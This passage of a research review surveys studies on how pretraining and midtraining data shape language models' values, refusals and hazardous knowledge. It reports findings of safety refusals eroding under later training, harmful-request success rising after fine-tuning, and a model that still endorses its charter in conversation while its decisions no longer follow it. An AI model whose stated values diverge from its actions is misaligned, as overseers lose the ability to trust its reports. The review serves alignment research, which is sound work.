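$$\text{erosion} = R_{\text{before}} - R_{\text{after}} \qquad\qquad \text{protection} = \text{erosion}_{\text{web}} - \text{erosion}_{\text{other}}$$

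Here *R* is the percentage of harmful requests that the model refuses. Refusal fell by 32.2 points in the web-text model and by 24.0 points in the safety-text model, so the safety text gave 8.2 points of protection, with a standard deviation of 0.9 over three seeds. The other four kinds of text gave little or no protection. In another comparison, two models trained on the same safety text and web pages in opposite orders, and the protection depended on the safety text coming last. Testing only after the first stage of post-training would not have shown a difference between the models.

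The effect nearly disappeared when the final stretch of training was tiny compared with the training before it. Leading models train on trillions of tokens, so 500 million at the end might have little effect on them.

### An assistant's values from the first token

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), a project led from the Swiss university EPFL, found that some effects require early exposure. The team inserted comments averaging 53 tokens into about 10% of a model's pretraining documents, adding 0.55% to the training text. In each comment, an imagined assistant reflects in the first person on the text so far, guided by a written list of values that the team calls a constitution.

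One model with 3 billion parameters received the comments throughout 500 billion tokens of pretraining, and another received them only at the end. Both models learned from exactly the same documents and comments, so the main difference was timing. All the models had the same post-training, with answers written in the voice of the same imagined assistant.

On moral dilemmas not targeted in training, the early model chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the late one, which did no better than a model trained without comments. The early model also followed the constitution more closely. It prioritised truthfulness and justice, while the late model favoured learning and creativity. For resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), however, comments at the end of pretraining worked at least as well as comments throughout, which is consistent with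 Lu and colleagues' results on refusal.

The advantage of early comments on dilemmas conflicts with Tice and colleagues' success with late documents, possibly because the late documents closely resembled the test, whereas Minder and colleagues inserted comments into ordinary web text and tested unfamiliar situations. Late examples may be enough to teach a particular kind of choice but not a general set of priorities. This explanation is tentative because neither team repeated its runs with different seeds.

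At 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the early model's advantage on the dilemmas was only about 4 points, and all the models scored similarly. Experiments on small proxy models could therefore have missed the effect almost entirely. Most of the advantage also disappeared when the post-training conversations used the original answers from public datasets instead of answers that matched the imagined assistant. The value of a text for a behaviour can therefore depend on the post-training as well as on the other sources and the token budget.

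The team also trained the finished models further on chemistry lessons. The early model still scored highest on values, though every model's scores fell. The success rate for one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Adding 5% safety examples to the chemistry data largely prevented both the drop in values scores and the rise in successful harmful requests.

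### Values that later training overrides

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, chose compassion for animals because developers seldom train for it, which makes the effect of added text easier to see. They took a post-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained one copy on fewer than 3,000 synthetic documents linking AI assistants with concern for animals, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. A language model then graded both copies' responses to 26 scenarios on criteria such as whether the response considers the animals' interests and suggests less harmful alternatives.

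The copy trained on documents scored 77% and the one trained on questions and answers scored 40%. After 2,500 examples of ordinary instruction training unrelated to animals, the scores were 48% and 42%. After 5,000 examples, both copies scored 52%.

Quantity could explain much of the initial 37-point gap, because the documents contained 5.12 million tokens to learn from and the answers only 0.19 million. The question-and-answer copy's score also rose from 40% to 52% through training unrelated to animals, so the test probably measures skill at answering as well as compassion. The documents' later loss of their advantage is harder to dismiss, and it differs from what Tice and colleagues found. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training may explain the difference, since they added documents to a finished assistant, while Tice and colleagues added them before any post-training.

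Although the animal documents never mentioned people, the model trained on them also showed more compassion for humans than a model trained on documents about urban density, both before and after further training. Training aimed at one value can therefore change a related one.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how easily later training can override values from midtraining, using models with up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned every model on 8,192 decisions where both motives lead to the same choice, and tested it on decisions where the two motives lead to different choices.

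After training on 190 million tokens of these documents, the largest charter model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the corresponding profit model chose profit 92% of the time. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with decisions that favoured the opposite motive lowered these rates to 13% and 46%. In conversation, the charter model still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before, so a researcher who only asked about its values would have missed the change.

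In a further test, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the seven rules, and the other two were covered only in midtraining. Charter documents raised compliance with those two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a model with 27 billion parameters. The gain was smaller when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone follow them. The synthetic documents in *Alignment Pretraining* contain many examples of AI systems making the right choice, which may be one reason for their large effect.

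### Removing knowledge and keeping toxic text

Filtering has been most clearly successful at limiting what models know. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge of hazardous biology out of open-weight models. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents that mention hazardous topics, and used harmless exam-style questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

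O'Brien and colleagues tested two filters. The stricter one removed every document with at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of pretraining documents and 9% of midtraining documents. The milder one used a small classifier to keep harmless midtraining documents, and removed only 5% at that stage. The researchers repeated some of the remaining text to keep the token budget the same. The filtered models knew much less about the hazardous topics, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted relearning those topics through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on them, over ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. However, the filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in a prompt, so the researchers recommend filtering as one safeguard among several.

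Removing one source often has little effect because the others overlap with it. A topic filter applies to every source at once and leaves no obvious substitute, so it can reveal a dependence that removing one source would not.

The same approach can backfire when a model needs to recognise what it should avoid. Longpre and colleagues found that both their toxicity filters and their quality filters made models worse at recognising toxic text. The quality filters also unexpectedly made the models produce *more* toxic text. Longpre and colleagues advise curbing toxic output after pretraining, but they did not test this.

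In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested correction after pretraining. They trained billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus increasing amounts of 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts, up to a quarter of the text. They kept the amount of C4 constant so that any harm could not come from losing clean text. They trained two models for each mixture.

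Their hypothesis concerns the directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts. A model with more concepts than dimensions has to let some of these directions overlap. The team measures the overlap of concept *i* as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i}\,\lvert v_i \cdot v_j \rvert$$

where each *v* is a direction of length one. A value of 0 means that the direction is independent of all the others, and 1 means that it coincides with another or is its exact opposite. If toxicity overlaps heavily with some harmless concept, suppressing one disturbs the other. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, rare patterns overlapped more with other patterns, and the overlap fell as they became more common.

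The larger models behaved as the hypothesis predicts. Models trained with 4chan text produced more toxic language at first, but simple classifiers could detect toxicity more accurately from their internal activity. Li and colleagues then shifted that activity away from toxicity as the models wrote. Up to a certain share of 4chan text, the models trained with it became less toxic than those trained on clean text and kept more of their general ability. The team does not recommend a share of 4chan text as high as 25%.

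The corrective method adjusts a model while it generates text, whereas most assistants are trained on conversations, so the result may not apply to ordinary post-training. The result resembles the reversal in Tice and colleagues' misaligned-text model, but their late misaligned documents had no such benefit, so bad examples in pretraining are evidently not always easy to correct.

### Ten experiments in one run

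A separate pretraining run for every hypothesis is expensive, so in *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) put ten experiments into a single run. They retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens and changed 1.8% of the text. One experiment inserted facts about invented people and things, another added mathematics problems, and a third planted answers to benchmark questions. They used the ordinary OLMo 2 model as the baseline for all ten.

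Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies and reproduced their main findings. Planting 4 copies of each answer inflated the model's score by about one percentage point, and planting 144 copies inflated it by 19 points.

The saving is valid only if the experiments do not affect one another. If *Y<sub>i</sub>* is the result of experiment *i*, independence means that

$$Y_i^{\{i\}} \overset{d}{=} Y_i^{\{i\}\,\cup\,T}$$

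for every set *T* of other experiments. The superscript lists the experiments in the run, and the sign means that the two results have the same distribution. Checking every combination would take more runs than the method saves.

Bordt and Pawelczyk instead continued training a partly trained model for a short time on text that was about 1% data from one experiment, and measured the results of all the other experiments. They did this for each experiment in turn, then once with all the data together. They also applied this check to benchmarks to confirm that it could detect interference. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy raised the score on ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points, as expected for two related sets of science questions. They found no significant interference among the ten experiments, although the check was unsuitable for one of them, on memorisation. The changes hardly affected overall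 performance, with scores of 55.2% and 55.5% on 10,000 other questions.

The method is less promising for values, because experiments on deception and flattery would both probably change how a model plays an assistant. Training on the animal documents has already shown that compassion can spread from one group to another. The amount of text needed is also a constraint, since Tice and colleagues' documents alone made up about 1% of the training text. Short runs may also miss interactions that develop slowly.

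### Repeating part of pretraining

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, save computation by repeating only a short stretch of training. Their recipe needs a model whose developers have released saved copies along with the data in its original order:

1. Choose test questions on which the model's behaviour changed between two saved copies.
2. Find the documents from that stretch of training that might explain the change.
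3. Alter or replace those documents, restart from the earlier copy, and compare the result with an unaltered repeat.

They applied it to facts that OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters learned early in training. To test whether a model learns a fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, from documents that mention both names, they replaced those documents and retrained for 150 or 500 steps. Accuracy on the chosen facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either name reduced accuracy to about that baseline, but this required changing 17% to 44% of the documents. Accuracy on other facts barely changed, which suggests that the drop was specific to the altered text.

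For science and general-knowledge questions, the team searched for relevant documents by keyword and with a neural network. Removing the keyword matches lowered the billion-parameter model's accuracy on the chosen SciQ questions from 90% to 48%, while removing the documents found by the neural search lowered it to 59%. Data attribution could also be used to identify candidate documents for removal.

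Exact repeats of the same stretch of training also gave different results, which the team attributes to the way many processors share the work. They therefore ran each condition three or five times. Repeats are practical for 150 steps but seldom for a whole pretraining run.

The recipe measures what a model learns in one stretch of training, and the model could learn the same facts later from other documents. The recipe is also hard to apply to an assistant's behaviour, because a model a few thousand steps into training can't yet hold a conversation. Starting from a late checkpoint and adding a short post-training stage would avoid that problem, but Nadkarni and colleagues tested only factual knowledge.

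### Natural sources

These experiments can detect effects that a benchmark average leaves out or counts with the wrong sign. The aligned documents in *Alignment Pretraining* lowered the average score on seven benchmarks by 4 points, so a program optimising that average would have left them out. They also made up only about 1% of the text, and mixture experiments seldom isolate such a small share. A domain's weight also does not show which of its documents affect a behaviour.

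These experiments provide much less evidence about natural sources. None of these studies removed books, news or Reddit from a corpus and then measured honesty, flattery or deception in the finished assistant. The synthetic documents had thousands of examples for each test question, usually with the AI's reasons spelled out. A natural source contains fewer relevant passages, and they often contradict one another. Results from concentrated text may therefore greatly overstate the effect of an ordinary source.

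Li and colleagues came closest to testing a natural source when they used 4chan, but they studied only toxicity. The filter for text about AI also removed natural text, but it did so from all kinds of web pages. Its most frequent triggers included technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks", and it also flagged a podcast about conflict between humans and a rival species. The drop from 45% to 31% in misaligned choices therefore can't be attributed to removing science fiction, safety research or any other particular kind of writing.

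A direct test would replace one natural source with a specified substitute, fully post-train every model, and repeat the runs. At the $35,000 per model that Tice and colleagues spent, testing six sources and a baseline with three seeds each would take 21 runs and about $735,000. Varying only the midtraining data would need about a tenth of the pretraining tokens, because all the models could start from the same pretrained checkpoint. This design would miss any effect that depends on early exposure, such as the one Minder and colleagues found.
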